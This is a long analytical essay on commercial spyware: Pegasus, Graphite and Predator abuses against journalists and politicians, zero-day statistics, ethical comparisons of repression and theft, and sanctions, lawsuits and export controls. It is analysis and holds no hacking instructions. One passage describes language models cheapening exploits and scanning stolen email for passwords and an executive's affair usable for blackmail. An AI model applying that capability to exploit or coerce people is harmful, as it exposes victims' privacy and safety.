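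The largest and most disputed source is a leaked list of more than 50,000 phone numbers. Forbidden Stories' *Pegasus Project*, a journalistic investigation that began publishing in 2021, describes them as numbers NSO's customers had selected for surveillance. Reporters identified more than 1,000 people on the list, including 189 journalists and over 600 politicians and officials, according to Current PH's *Probe shows Israel-developed malware being used to spy on journalists, activists* (2021). NSO said it saw no connection between the list and the use of its technology.

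The WhatsApp documents make that denial hard to sustain. On May 9, 2019, an NSO sales representative sent the support centre a screenshot of a failed demonstration attack on an American number. The leaked list shows that someone selected the same number that day. It appears in groups of numbers that match two NSO demonstration systems, "Sales 3" and "Sales 6".

The list therefore reflects real activity on Pegasus systems, but it also contains tests, and an entry does not prove that an attack succeeded or even took place. The list also cannot show what share of Pegasus use was abusive, because reporters identified the people behind only about 2% of the numbers and were probably more likely to recognise a journalist or minister than a drug dealer.

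Official inquiries can use records that researchers never see. In April 2024, Poland's prosecutor general, Adam Bodnar, told parliament that three state agencies had used Pegasus on 578 people between 2017 and 2022. That total does not depend on victims noticing the spyware, but it includes both proper and improper investigations. In January 2026, Israel's State Comptroller confirmed that police had used spyware without approval, CTech reported.

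### Morocco, Italy and the European Parliament

Morocco's domestic intelligence agency, the DGST, used other spyware before Pegasus. In *Morocco Denied Using Pegasus. Documents and Insider Accounts Tell a Different Story* (Bautista, Layan and colleagues, 2026), a former agent who goes by Safir says the agency once bought about 50 new Samsung phones, infected them and gave them to shops that sold them cheaply to protesters. After adopting Pegasus in late 2017, the agency no longer needed to do this. The user that investigators believe to be Morocco selected close to 13,000 of the numbers on the leaked list, about a quarter of the total.

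One target was Omar Radi, a journalist investigating land seizures and the wealth of the king's associates. Agents had already bugged his home and followed his mother. Safir said they turned to Pegasus because Radi was so careful that nothing else had worked. Amnesty International revealed the hacking in June 2020, and police arrested him the following month. He was later sentenced to six years in prison on separate charges of espionage and rape, then pardoned in 2024. No public evidence shows what Pegasus contributed to the prosecution, because the agency was also watching him in many other ways.

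Morocco denies using Pegasus. Le360's *Pegasus, Season Two* (2026), a rebuttal from a Moroccan news site, dismisses the new findings as the work of one questionable source and an "invisible whistleblower". Safir is anonymous, but Bautista and colleagues also obtained internal files and confirmed parts of what he said with other security sources. They reviewed findings by France's cybersecurity agency, which had identified the same attack accounts that Amnesty International found on the phones of Moroccan activists and French journalists.

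The Italian case involves Graphite, a rival product from Paragon. In January 2025 WhatsApp warned Francesco Cancellato, editor of the news site Fanpage.it, that someone had targeted him with it. In April Apple sent a spyware warning to his colleague Ciro Pellegrino and to another European journalist, who remains anonymous. Citizen Lab's *Graphite Caught* concludes with high confidence that a single Paragon customer attacked both Pellegrino and the anonymous journalist, because the same iMessage account appeared on their phones. A zero-click attack infected the anonymous journalist's phone in January and early February, when Apple had no patch for it.

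An Italian parliamentary committee acknowledged in June 2025 that the government had used Graphite on two other men, Luca Casarini and Giuseppe Caccia, who work with a charity that rescues migrants at sea. The committee could not determine who had targeted Cancellato. Paragon said it had offered to help find out and that it had ended its Italian contracts when the government refused. Italy's intelligence department said it had declined because it did not want to reveal its activities to Paragon, and denied that the company alone had ended the relationship. The committee chose to query Paragon's databases itself. A foreign customer may have targeted Cancellato, or the records may have been incomplete.

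Stelios Kouloglou, a Greek member of the European Parliament, served on the committee investigating Pegasus. Citizen Lab's *Espionage Against the European Parliament* (July 2026) reports that a Pegasus customer infected his phone on October 21, 2022 and again on March 6 and 7, 2023. Committee members were exchanging drafts of their first report when the first infection occurred. Kouloglou was in hospital that day, and his visitors included Thanasis Koukakis, a journalist whose own phone had been hacked with Predator. The spyware could have captured the drafts and the conversations in the room, but investigators do not know what the attackers took.

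Citizen Lab found no sign that Greece was responsible for the 2022 attack on Kouloglou. The account used in that attack had also been used against Russian- and Belarusian-speaking exiles in Europe, so the customer probably held a licence covering several European countries.

Better defences might have prevented the second infection. Apple had sent Kouloglou a warning four days earlier, but he does not recall seeing it. His phone was still running iOS 15.5, although Apple had already released newer versions that fixed the flaws behind the exploit probably used. Customers can therefore keep using old exploits on phones that have not been updated, as the thieves who used Coruna did.

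### People whose phones nobody hacked

An infected phone also exposes everyone who writes to its owner. In its training material, NSO recommends exploiting this when a target has no smartphone or is too careful, by hacking people around the target, a tactic it calls "close-circle infection". Documented targets of Pegasus include relatives, including children, of journalists and opposition politicians.

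The most serious claim of this kind comes from the Saudi dissident Omar Abdulaziz, who says that Saudi Arabia used Pegasus to intercept his messages with the journalist Jamal Khashoggi, whom Saudi agents killed in 2018. His lawyers argued that the hacking contributed significantly to the decision to murder Khashoggi, according to Scoop's *Pegasus Rides Again*. NSO denies that its technology had any part in the killing. Even if the interception took place, outsiders cannot tell how much it influenced the decision.

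Evidence of self-censorship is mostly testimony. Khadija Ismayilova, an Azerbaijani journalist whose phone was repeatedly infected over nearly three years, said she felt guilty afterwards. Radi changes his phone number every year and still looks over his shoulder in the street. The Knight Institute, an American free-speech organisation, filed a brief supporting WhatsApp in May 2026, arguing that spyware threatens free expression and the press (Knight Institute, *WhatsApp v. NSO Group*, 2026).

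The effect of spyware is hard to separate from that of other repression. One of the Moroccan protesters who received an infected phone withdrew from politics for years, but police had also arrested him several times, and he did not see the photographs that agents had taken through the phone until reporters showed them to him. Fear of being watched can make people stop talking to journalists or joining protests, whether or not anyone has hacked them. A hack that nobody suspects does not have this effect, although the information it yields may lead to an arrest.

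### Google's count of zero-days

Google counted 90 zero-days exploited in 2025, compared with 78 in 2024 and 100 in 2023. Its researchers linked 42 of the 2025 flaws to a type of attacker: 18 to spyware vendors, 15 to state espionage groups and 9 to criminals. Those figures, which include likely attributions, appear in The Record's *Google says 90 zero-days exploited in 2025 as commercial vendor activity grows* (2026). Firm attributions alone total 15 for vendors and 12 for states, according to Computer Weekly's *Spyware suppliers exploit more zero-days than nation states* (2026).

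It was the first year in which Charrier and colleagues attributed more zero-days to vendors than to traditional state groups. The lead is only three flaws, and another 48 have no attribution. If state groups were behind four more of those 48 than vendors were, the order would reverse. Google says most of the vendors it tracks sell mainly to governments, so the figures largely compare governments that buy their exploits with governments that develop or obtain them in other ways.

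A count of detected flaws also depends on where researchers can look. State groups concentrate on routers and security appliances, which usually lack monitoring software, and Charrier and colleagues think their count for such devices is too low. If researchers caught one in five of the zero-days that vendors use but only one in ten of those that state groups use, the 18 vendor and 15 state zero-days they found would represent 90 and 150. Vendors are also getting better at hiding, so the count could instead miss a larger share of their zero-days than of the states'.

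The number of flaws is a poor measure of harm. A chain of three exploits against one person adds three to the total, while a single flaw that a customer uses on hundreds of people adds one. Attacks on phones with old software, like the second one on Kouloglou, may not add to it at all. Some of the rise in mobile zero-days, from 9 in 2024 to 15 in 2025, came from longer chains and from researchers recovering more of each chain.

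### The vendors' defence

NSO makes the same argument about encryption as the police, and adds that its customers would help suspects evade their operations by revealing them. NSO Group's *Transparency and Responsibility Report 2021* (2021) reported 60 customers in 40 countries, about half of them intelligence agencies. The company credits its technology with preventing bombings, freeing kidnapped children and breaking up paedophile rings. One unnamed customer attributed more than 50 arrests of drug traffickers in a year to Pegasus, and another said it had caught a man wanted for over a decade.

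Some of these claims are probably true, because a tool that can read a suspect's messages and locate the phone would help in many investigations. But NSO doesn't name the countries or the cases, so nobody can look up the court records or judge whether police would have made the arrests anyway.

NSO also says it screens customers by scoring each country on human rights, corruption and the rule of law, and by considering which agency wants the product. It keeps a list of more than 55 countries it will not sell to. It reports that it rejected about 15% of potential new Pegasus sales over human rights concerns between May 2020 and April 2021. According to the company, its contracts limit use to serious crime and terrorism and require approval from someone independent of the operator, such as a court.

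In The Record's *Spyware maker is hijacking diplomatic efforts to limit commercial hacking*, Natalia Krapiva of the digital rights group Access Now points out that Israel, which licenses NSO's exports, has approved sales to Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Azerbaijan and Rwanda. The screening may have stopped sales to worse customers, but it allowed sales to governments with long records of jailing critics.

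NSO has also ended contracts with customers, five of them between 2016 and 2021, at a cost of $100 million, The Jerusalem Post reported. VSquare reports that the WhatsApp lawsuit later revealed that ten government clients in total had lost access after reports of abuse. That is a sizeable number for a company with 60 customers, and it shows both that NSO can act and that its screening often failed. The company depended heavily on others to find the abuse, with outside complaints or press reports prompting eleven of its twelve misuse inquiries in 2020.

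NSO says that allegations of misuse amounted to less than 0.5% of customers' uses of Pegasus over three years. That figure counts only complaints, and most targets never learn that they were targeted. If, hypothetically, only one in twenty wrongly targeted people found out and complained, a complaint rate of 0.5% would mean that 10% of uses were abusive. Nobody knows the real proportion who find out and complain.

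NSO Group's *Transparency and Responsibility Report 2023* (2023) has the same weakness. The company reported a significant fall in reports of misuse during 2022 and 2023 and credited its own compliance work. Both known infections of Kouloglou's phone occurred in those years, and he did not ask Citizen Lab to examine it until May 2026. NSO's January 2026 report did not give the number of customers it had, or how many it had rejected or dropped.

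An independent inspector with access to a customer's server could test much of this. Pegasus organises targets by case, so the inspector could compare the phone numbers with the court orders that are supposed to authorise each attack.

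## Is targeted repression worse than mass crime?

In two months of 2019, Pegasus customers attacked 1,223 people through WhatsApp. The thieves who used Coruna reportedly hacked more than 42,000 iPhones. The thieves did far more harm if every victim counts equally, but few people would treat an emptied cryptocurrency wallet and a journalist's exposed sources as equal losses. The weight given to each loss affects the comparison between secret and published tools, because people tend to associate secret tools with repression and published ones with theft.

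### Two kinds of harm

Targeted repression means hacking people because of their political role, for example as journalists, opposition politicians or human rights workers. It has relatively few victims, and the attacker is often the authority they would turn to for help. Mass criminal use means hacking large numbers of people for money. Criminals pick victims who have something to steal, or attack whoever is vulnerable. The state usually wants to protect those victims.

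| | Targeted repression | Mass criminal use |
|---|---|---|
| Number of victims | Usually dozens to thousands | Often thousands or more |
| Severity | From lost privacy to prison or death | Mostly lost money or data, sometimes death |
| Reversibility | Nobody can make an exposed source secret again | Banks can refund some losses, and backups can restore files |
| Chance of redress | Poor if the attacker controls the police | Better, though many thieves work from abroad |
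| Effect on other people | Sources stop talking to journalists | Hospitals and other services break down |

A Kenyan case shows how hard it can be to get redress when the police may be responsible. The Committee to Protect Journalists' *Spyware installed on Kenyan filmmakers' phones in police custody* (2025) reports that police arrested four filmmakers on May 2, 2025 over a BBC documentary about the killing of protesters. The BBC said the four had not worked on it. Police released them the next day but kept their phones until July 10. Citizen Lab found that someone had installed FlexiSPY, a monitoring program that anyone can buy, on two of the phones around May 21, while police still had them. If thieves had done this, the filmmakers could have gone to the police. Instead, their lawyer gave the findings to a court. They had that recourse only because Kenya has courts that might listen and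 researchers happened to examine the phones.

The two kinds of harm differ less clearly in severity. Ransomware gangs want money, but some of their attacks probably kill people. In *Hacked to Pieces?*, McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay studied 74 ransomware attacks that hit 163 American hospitals between 2016 and 2021, using records from Medicare, the public insurance programme that mainly covers older people. Among patients already in hospital when an attack began, they estimated 7.7 more deaths there per 1,000 patients than at hospitals that were not attacked, or 12 more than at hospitals attacked later. The lower estimate was only marginally significant, but the published version of the study puts the relative increase at 34–38%, according to its abstract, as quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Effects of Ransomware Attacks on Hospitals and Patients* (2026).

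McGlave and colleagues found no similar rise in deaths within 30 days of discharge. Some of the patients may have been so ill that they would have died within weeks anyway, or the data may be too noisy to show a difference.

The attacks also affected patients at hospitals that were still working. *Ransomware Attacks, ED Visits and Inpatient Admissions in Targeted and Nearby Hospitals* (2024) cites a study in which an attack on four facilities increased emergency visits at nearby ones by 15%. McGlave and colleagues found that neighbouring hospitals took in most of the displaced patients and had no detectable rise in deaths.

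### A robbery and a leak

Suppose criminals use one hacking tool to steal $500 from each of 100,000 people, and a government uses another to identify the sources of 50 journalists shortly before an election. Which is worse depends on what one thinks makes harm bad, so this section considers the case under three different views.

The simplest method is to add up everyone's losses. The thieves take $50 million in total, $500 from each victim, but losing $500 hurts a poor person more than a rich one. If the loss is ten times as bad for the poorest 10,000 victims as for the rest, the total harm is the same as taking $95 million from people who could easily afford it.

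For the journalists, suppose the government jails ten sources and gets another 50 fired. If each prison term counts as $1 million of harm and each lost job as $100,000, the total is $15 million, and the robbery is much worse. But frightening sources into silence might also change the election result. If a worse government would cost each of the country's 20 million people $10, the loss would be $200 million. The exposure would be the greater harm only if it had more than a 40% chance of changing the result. At $100 per person, a 4% chance would be enough. The ranking therefore depends mostly on the damage to the election, which is the hardest part to estimate.

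Some people object to adding up small losses until they outweigh a grave one. Voorhoeve (2014), in *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, notes that when we cannot save everyone, many people would save a large number from being permanently bedridden rather than save one person from death, but would not let someone die to spare any number of people a very minor harm. He defends a principle that fits both judgments, under which a smaller harm counts against a larger one only if it is serious enough by comparison.

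A rights-based view could apply the same test to hacking. A comfortable person's claim not to lose $500 is arguably too weak to weigh against someone else's claim not to go to prison. In that case 90,000 of the robberies would not count, and they still would not count if there were 90 million. But the poorest victims might need the $500 for rent. Their claims would still count, and 10,000 evictions could outweigh ten prison terms. This view therefore ranks the exposure as worse only if the robbery does little serious harm to anyone. A defender of rights might add that a government wrongs people more by jailing its critics than by failing to catch thieves, which would strengthen the case that the exposure is worse.

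A third view, from the republican tradition in political philosophy, is that unchecked power is itself objectionable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains it with the example of slaves whose master mostly leaves them alone. If freedom only means that nobody interferes with you, these slaves are fairly free, which many people find hard to accept. Republicans conclude that freedom requires the absence of domination, meaning that nobody can interfere with you at will.

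*A republican account of the value of privacy* (Roberts, 2015) extends this to people who never discover they have lost their privacy and suffer no consequences. Quentin Skinner, a historian of political thought, applied it to email in an expanded version of an interview by Richard Marshall: "What is offensive to liberty is the very existence of such arbitrary power." On this view, the exposure is worse than the robbery even if the government files the sources' names away and never arrests anyone. It also affects far more people than the 50 journalists and their sources, because the government has this power over anyone who might speak to a reporter.

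Judging by domination does not always make the journalists' case worse, though. If the police protect the thieves in return for a share of the money, the robbery victims are dominated too. And a government has less arbitrary power if independent courts can stop it from misusing what it learns. Skinner accepts that security may require some surveillance, but wants people to know in advance what the state watches and the watchers to answer to parliament. *Surveillance, freedom and the republic*, however, argues that surveillance power has outgrown the traditional republican checks. Secret exploits partly support that worry, because people cannot challenge a hack in court if they don't know about it.

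The three views disagree most about unnoticed spying that leads to no arrest. It adds little to a count of losses, yet a republican would consider it a serious wrong. Much of the disagreement over commercial spyware is of this kind, and better data on its victims would not settle it.

### Do closed tools repress and open tools rob?

Governments have often used cheap public tools against their critics. TIMEP, a Middle East policy institute, describes research that lists repurposed criminal software as one of three main kinds of attack on civil society, alongside states' own operations and spyware sold only to governments.

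Syria is the best-documented case. *Quantum of Surveillance* (Galperin, Marquis-Boire and Scott-Railton, 2013) traces attacks on the Syrian opposition back to late 2011. The attackers combined well-informed deception with remote-access tools, which let someone control a computer from a distance, copy its files and turn on its camera. One of these tools cost €350, another cost €40, and a third, DarkComet, was free, according to *When Governments Hack Opponents* (Marczak, Scott-Railton and colleagues). Arabic-language hacker forums also offered pirated copies.

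The attackers disguised DarkComet as a program for encrypting Skype calls, which appealed to activists who feared surveillance. The fake program came with a promotional video and a window full of buttons that did nothing. Activists noticed that soon after government forces arrested someone, that person's accounts began sending malicious files to their contacts. Former detainees said interrogators had confronted them with material from their own computers. The evidence linking the attacks to the government is circumstantial but strong. Marczak and colleagues relied on files that targets sent them, so they could not measure how common such attacks were.

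In Bahrain, the attackers sometimes needed even less. In December 2012 someone sent a link to an account that criticised the king under a pseudonym. The link went through a free website that records the internet address of anyone who clicks. About 22 hours after the link was created, prosecutors had an address to trace, and it belonged to the father of 17-year-old Ali Al-Shofa. A court sentenced the boy to a year in prison for insulting the king. Bahrain also used FinSpy, spyware sold only to governments, but its known targets lived mainly abroad, while critics within reach of the police could be arrested once they were identified.

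Marczak and colleagues also found the United Arab Emirates using Hacking Team's spyware in 2012. They later stopped receiving samples of it from Emirati targets and began seeing cheap tools instead. The government may have switched, or it may just have hidden the expensive spyware better. Israel has approved NSO sales to the Emirates, so the Emirati government evidently saw a use for both cheap and expensive tools.

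Price matters even less once police have the phone. A Citizen Lab researcher told The Record that FlexiSPY, the program in the Kenyan case, is far cheaper and easier to detect than spyware made for states, but can do similar things once installed. Citizen Lab's *Something to Remember Us By* describes a phone that Russian authorities returned to its owner with spyware on it. The spyware closely resembled a program attributed to a Russian government contractor. The owner also reported beatings and pressure to become an informant. Both tools gave the authorities access to the phone owner's messages, though only FlexiSPY was on public sale.

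Cheap spyware can also be used against repressive governments. New Lines' *How a Spyware App Compromised Assad's Army* reports that in 2024 Syrian officers installed an app that promised them about $40 a month in aid. The app asked for their rank and unit, then installed SpyMax, a spyware program that costs about $500, or nothing if pirated. It probably compromised thousands of phones in the months before Assad's army collapsed. Nobody has identified the operator or shown how much the stolen information contributed to the defeat. Malpedia's *SpyMax*, a reference page on the program, also lists reports of its use in bank fraud.

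The claim that open tools are used for theft is closer to the truth, but thieves also use closed tools, as the Coruna thefts showed. Ransomware developers often restrict their software to paying customers, renting it to the criminals who carry out the attacks. Those criminals may also use public or pirated tools to move around the victim's network, as the attackers of Ireland's health service did with Cobalt Strike.

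Closed tools still make the biggest difference against careful people whom the police cannot reach. The cheap programs in Syria worked only if the target opened a file, and FlexiSPY required someone to handle the phone. A zero-click exploit requires neither. Moroccan agents reportedly turned to Pegasus because nothing else had worked on Omar Radi. Restricting closed tools would therefore help exiles and cautious journalists more than it would help activists whom police can trick or arrest. The Carnegie Endowment, an American research institute, points out that cheap tools also make a government harder to identify. Leaked code has a similar effect.

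### Does a high price protect the public?

Defenders of the closed trade can argue that its prices protect ordinary people, because a government that pays millions for an exploit has to save it for important targets. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) makes a broader version of this argument about human effort. It argues that attackers can put a lot of work into one valuable victim or use a crude attack on millions, but can almost never do both, so most people need not worry about a skilled attacker studying them personally.

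Their simple model of a criminal's profit shows why the price of an exploit does not always limit the number of victims:

profit = profit per victim × number of victims − cost of finding the flaw and writing the exploit

A thief who pays $5 million for an iPhone exploit chain and makes $500 from each victim needs 10,000 victims to break even. A high price keeps many thieves out of the market, but those who do buy must attack more people to recover their money, and each additional attack costs them very little.

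The argument works better for a buyer who is afraid of losing the exploit. If each attack has a 0.1% chance of exposing it, as in the earlier example, every additional target adds an expected cost of $5,000 for an exploit chain that would cost $5 million to replace. A spy agency would accept that cost to read a foreign minister's messages, but probably not to read a shopkeeper's. Spyware licence limits and the time staff need to read what they collect also keep down the number of targets.

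These limits protect people the buyer cares little about. A government that can afford only 20 targets will start with the people it considers most threatening, who may be terrorists but may also be its best-known critics. High prices can therefore keep the public fairly safe while leaving journalists as exposed as before.

If the replacement price falls from $5 million to $50,000, the expected cost of another target falls from $5,000 to $50, and the thief needs only 100 victims to break even. Software with a few thousand users, previously too obscure to interest criminals, becomes worth attacking. In May 2025 Carlini and colleagues expected AI to have this effect mainly through easy flaws in little-used programs, because models were then worse than human experts at attacking well-protected systems. Models have improved much since, as Shehada and Qian's cheap exploits for patched Linux flaws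 show.

AI also makes it much cheaper to read stolen messages. Carlini and colleagues had models search half a million emails to and from 150 employees of Enron, a failed American energy company. Searching for passwords and similar secrets cost about $60 to $100 with the cheapest models, or less than 70 cents per employee. A model also found, without human help, that an executive was having an affair with a colleague. A criminal could use that for blackmail, or a government could use it to discredit an opponent. Someone did something similar to the Syrian rebel commander Abdul Razzaq Tlass, who lost his position after sexual videos of him appeared online.

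Carlini and colleagues focused on criminals because they thought well-funded states already had the resources they needed. Police in poor countries are less likely to have those resources. An essay from the University of Toronto's Munk School describes how off-the-shelf spyware has given security forces with few resources access to advanced surveillance. Cheaper exploits and automated reading of the data they collect would let them watch more people. A government looking for a journalist's sources could then search the phones of thousands of officials who might have talked, without touching the journalist's phone.

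## What has restrained spyware vendors

Defenders of the closed market argue that it is easier to govern because spyware vendors have names, owners and bank accounts. A court can fine NSO, they say, and a government can cut off its suppliers, but nobody can do either to everyone who has downloaded Mimikatz. Since 2021 governments and technology companies have tried most of the available methods of restraining vendors, with very uneven results.

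### American blacklists and sanctions

In November 2021 the US Commerce Department put NSO and another Israeli vendor, Candiru, on its Entity List, which restricts exports to the foreign companies it names. An American firm must ask permission to sell them a server or a software licence, and officials start from a "presumption of denial", according to Techdirt's *Israeli Malware Merchants NSO Group, Candiru Added To Commerce Department Export Blacklist* (2021). The listing does not freeze NSO's money. The Biden administration later added three more measures.

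| Measure | What it does | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|
| Entity List (NSO and Candiru 2021, Intellexa 2023) | Restricts American exports to the company | NSO still listed in June 2026 |
| Executive Order 14093 (2023) | Bars US agencies from using spyware that endangers American security or that foreign governments are likely to abuse | In force; the White House reportedly had no plan to rescind it in March 2026 |
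| Visa restrictions (2024) | Deny entry to people who misuse spyware or profit from its misuse, and to their close relatives | Applied to 13 people in the first round, whom the State Department did not name |
| Treasury sanctions on Intellexa (2024) | Freeze American assets and forbid Americans to deal with those listed | Intellexa and its founder still listed after the Treasury removed three people in December 2025 |

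The blacklisting hurt NSO. Within three weeks, the rating agency Moody's warned that the company might default on about $500 million of debt. In August 2022 NSO cut around 100 jobs, and its chief executive, Shalev Hulio, stepped down. The debt predated the listing, so the listing was probably not the only cause of NSO's troubles. Nor did the listing stop NSO's people from starting other companies. *After Pegasus Was Blacklisted, Its CEO Swore Off Spyware* (Gee, 2024) found Hulio involved in several cybersecurity ventures with former NSO colleagues.

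NSO has tried to get off the Entity List. It spent at least $7.6 million on American lobbyists between 2020 and 2024, according to *Will NSO's US Lobbying Pay Off Under Trump?* (Panagiotopoulos, 2026). Removal requires a review by Commerce, State, Defense and other departments. NSO has also arranged a sale to American investors led by the film producer Robert Simonds. Panagiotopoulos points out that the list covers only foreign companies, so an American corporate structure could make NSO's listing redundant. In November 2025, as it was completing the deal, NSO appointed David Friedman, President Trump's former ambassador to Israel, as chairman, according to *Former US ambassador to Israel named chair of spyware firm NSO Group* (Kabri). NSO was still on the list in June 2026, according to *Meta takes legal action against Israeli spyware firm NSO* (The Straits Times, 2026).

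Treasury sanctions are harsher because banks in many countries avoid anyone on the sanctions list. They are harder to apply to Intellexa, which Atlantic Council's *Markets matter* (2024) describes as a complex web of holding companies and vendors. Recorded Future saw much of Predator's server network disappear after the first sanctions in 2024 and return within months. In December 2025 Google reported that Intellexa had "adapted, evaded restrictions, and continues selling digital weapons".

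After the Treasury removed three of the seven sanctioned individuals from its list later the same month, five US senators (2026) quoted that finding in a letter of protest. According to the letter, one of the three was a specialist in offshore companies who had held leading roles in several Intellexa firms, another was the true owner of the company with the rights to distribute Predator, and the third was a top executive. The Hacker News (2025) reported that the Treasury attributed the removals to its "normal administrative process" and said the three had shown they had separated themselves from Intellexa.

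If that is true, the sanctions worked on those three people, since nobody has a reason to leave a sanctioned company if they can never come off the sanctions list. But the Treasury published no evidence, and it did not give Senate committee staff the briefing they had requested beforehand.

### WhatsApp in court

A technology company can sue a spyware vendor without waiting for a government to act. WhatsApp sued NSO in October 2019 for using WhatsApp's servers to attack about 1,400 devices. In December 2024 Judge Phyllis Hamilton found NSO liable for violating federal and Californian hacking laws and breaking WhatsApp's terms of service. In May 2025 a jury awarded WhatsApp $444,719 in compensation and $167.3 million in punitive damages.

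In October 2025 Hamilton limited the punitive damages to nine times the $444,719 in compensation, which reduced the total award to $4,447,190 (Mealey's *Stay Of Injunction Pending Appeal Denied In Meta Fraud Suit*, 2025). According to trial testimony, NSO's standard price for Pegasus between 2018 and 2020 was about $7 million, so one sale at that price would have covered the reduced award.

Hamilton's injunction is a bigger threat to NSO. It bars the company from creating WhatsApp accounts and from developing, using or selling any technology that interacts with WhatsApp, and it orders NSO to destroy its existing code for this (Rijo, 2026, *WhatsApp loses contempt bid against NSO over 23 alleged spyware accounts*). NSO told the court that such an order could "force NSO out of business", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *NSO Group appeals order requiring it to stop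 targeting WhatsApp*. *Meta alleges NSO violated spyware injunction with new WhatsApp attacks* reports that Pegasus accounted for all of the company's sales in 2025. But Pegasus can also attack iPhones through iMessage, so losing WhatsApp would not necessarily end Pegasus.

WhatsApp had good reason to doubt that NSO would stop voluntarily. Court filings show that NSO developed another way to attack phones through WhatsApp and used it even after the lawsuit began. In June 2026 WhatsApp asked Judge Hamilton to hold NSO in contempt of the injunction. An investigator at Meta, which owns WhatsApp, had connected 23 new accounts and a series of malicious links to NSO. WhatsApp withheld the details behind this conclusion because NSO could have used them to avoid detection.

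On October 16 Hamilton rejected the request because WhatsApp had not provided the "clear and convincing evidence" the law requires. She did not find that NSO had obeyed the injunction. Apple had dropped its lawsuit against NSO in September 2024 for a similar reason, according to *Judge denies WhatsApp's bid to hold spyware maker in contempt* (Smalley, 2026). Natalia Krapiva of Access Now told Smalley that requiring such disclosures would lead to "complete impunity for the spyware industry". But a court also can't punish a company based solely on its opponent's claims. WhatsApp could show its evidence to the judge confidentially, although NSO's lawyers would normally need to see it too in order to answer it.

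NSO has appealed the findings of liability, the damages and the injunction. Both sides were still filing arguments in mid-2026, according to the Knight Institute, and the appeal remains undecided. Hamilton refused to suspend the injunction in the meantime. NSO had argued, among other things, that the injunction would stop the US government from using its products, CyberScoop reported.

### Criminal cases

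Prosecutors can threaten individuals with prison. In February 2026 an Athens court convicted Intellexa's founder, Tal Dilian, and three others of misdemeanours, including violating the confidentiality of telephone communications, over attacks in Greece using Predator spyware. They would serve at most eight years, but the court suspended the sentences pending an appeal. Dilian denies wrongdoing. The United States had removed another of the four, Sara Hamou, from its sanctions list two months before the conviction.

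All four defendants were businesspeople. No official stood trial with them because in 2024 a prosecutor at Greece's Supreme Court had cleared the state's agencies of involvement with Predator. The court therefore punished suppliers without establishing who had chosen the targets.

Polish prosecutors pursued the customers. On December 1, 2026, they announced charges against nine people in connection with the use of Pegasus, according to *Polish prime minister Donald Tusk alleges NSO Group access to eavesdropping* (Starks, 2026). The next day, Tusk claimed that NSO had "had full access" to what the previous government collected with Pegasus. NSO did not respond, but it has long denied having such access. Proof of that access would make it much harder for NSO to leave all responsibility to its customers. The justice minister listed Tusk's wife and daughter among the targets. The investigation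 gained momentum only after the party that had run the surveillance lost power, and few countries where spyware is abused can count on such a change of government.

Courts also need help from abroad. Spain's High Court investigated Pegasus attacks on the prime minister and other ministers, but shelved the case in 2023 because Israel had not answered its requests for information. It reopened the case after France sent evidence, then closed it again in January 2026 because Israel still had not answered. The court could not identify who had used the spyware, even though its maker was known.

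### Export licences and a voluntary code

Export controls let a government block a sale before any harm occurs. Israel, which licenses NSO's exports, reportedly cut the number of countries eligible for its cyber exports from 102 to 37 in late 2021, soon after the American blacklisting. The European Union introduced stricter rules for surveillance exports the same year.

Breaking these rules can be a crime. In 2023 German prosecutors charged four former managers of FinFisher, whose FinSpy spyware was used by Bahrain, with supplying Turkey without a licence. FinFisher had filed for insolvency in 2022, while the prosecutors were investigating. This is one of the clearest cases where the law helped put a vendor out of business.

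Export licensing is only as effective as the government that issues the licenses. Greece acknowledged that it had licensed Intellexa to export Predator to Madagascar. Vendors can also sell through a country with looser rules, which the Atlantic Council calls a "stepping stone" jurisdiction, or through a reseller that repackages the product. By 2012 the Italian company RCS Lab was helping to sell Hacking Team's spyware to agencies in Bangladesh, Pakistan and Turkmenistan. A vendor may also own the reseller, which makes it hard to tell from the name on the contract who made the spyware.

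In 2024 Britain and France launched the Pall Mall Process, a series of talks meant to get governments to agree on common rules for commercial hacking tools. In April 2025 the talks produced a code of practice, under which states should use such tools lawfully and with supervision, vet suppliers, and consider export controls and sanctions against irresponsible ones. Israel did not support the code, but more than twenty countries did, including Italy and Poland, whose own agencies have used spyware on activists or politicians.

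The code is voluntary and has no penalties. It groups resellers and brokers together as "intermediaries", and the Atlantic Council complains that it contains little about what they do. In March 2026 participants were still working on a separate code for companies.

NSO already uses the process in its publicity. In its January 2026 transparency report, it described itself as a participant and said its safeguards closely match the code's principles. According to Panagiotopoulos, French and British officials protested that they had never invited NSO and that it had only answered a consultation open to anyone.

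### Regulators who want to buy

The United States has done more than any other country to restrain spyware vendors, but its agencies also want the vendors' products. The FBI obtained Pegasus in 2019 for testing and seriously considered using it. In 2022 L3Harris, Trenchant's owner, held talks about buying NSO's technology and dropped the idea after the White House objected. Friedman now says he wants to sign up American police forces as NSO customers.

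The 2023 executive order was meant to use this demand to restrain vendors. The American government is a rich customer, and a vendor that wants its business has a reason to avoid clients who would make its product ineligible. But the order allows agencies to use spyware that passes their risk assessment, and outsiders rarely see how they decide.

The order's first major test involved Paragon, the maker of Graphite. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that arrests and deports immigrants, signed a $2 million contract with Paragon in September 2024. The Biden administration paused the contract to check whether it complied with the order, according to Truthout's *Lawmakers Demand Information About Potential Use of Paragon Spyware by ICE*. In December, the American private equity firm AE Industrial Partners bought Paragon and then merged it with the Virginia company REDLattice.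 The Trump administration lifted the pause in August 2025, after WhatsApp linked Graphite to attacks on journalists and activists.

ICE has given an unclear account of what followed. In a letter dated April 1, 2026, its acting director, Todd Lyons, told members of Congress that he had approved "cutting-edge technological tools" against drug traffickers who use encrypted messages. Michigan Public (2026) called the letter ICE's first indication that it was using Graphite. But the letter named no company or contract, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE to gain access to sophisticated foreign-made spyware*. According to a federal notice, the Paragon contract had closed on January 20. In May the Department of Homeland Security said ICE no longer had any relationship with Paragon or the company that acquired it.

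If both statements are accurate, ICE either stopped using Graphite in the meantime or uses another product. Julie Mao, a lawyer suing for the records, asked NPR reporter Joffe-Block (2026) which spyware ICE uses if it isn't Paragon's. 404 Media's *We Sued ICE to Get Its Spyware Contract* reports that ICE has released the contract documents almost entirely blacked out. On July 23 the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee (2026) published another letter asking about the purchase and possible use of Graphite.

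A ban on spyware would be simpler to enforce than a rule that lets agencies buy from acceptable vendors, but few governments want to give spyware up. Governments that buy selectively gain influence over vendors, but their purchases also win those vendors allies within government.

### One company's losses and the size of the market

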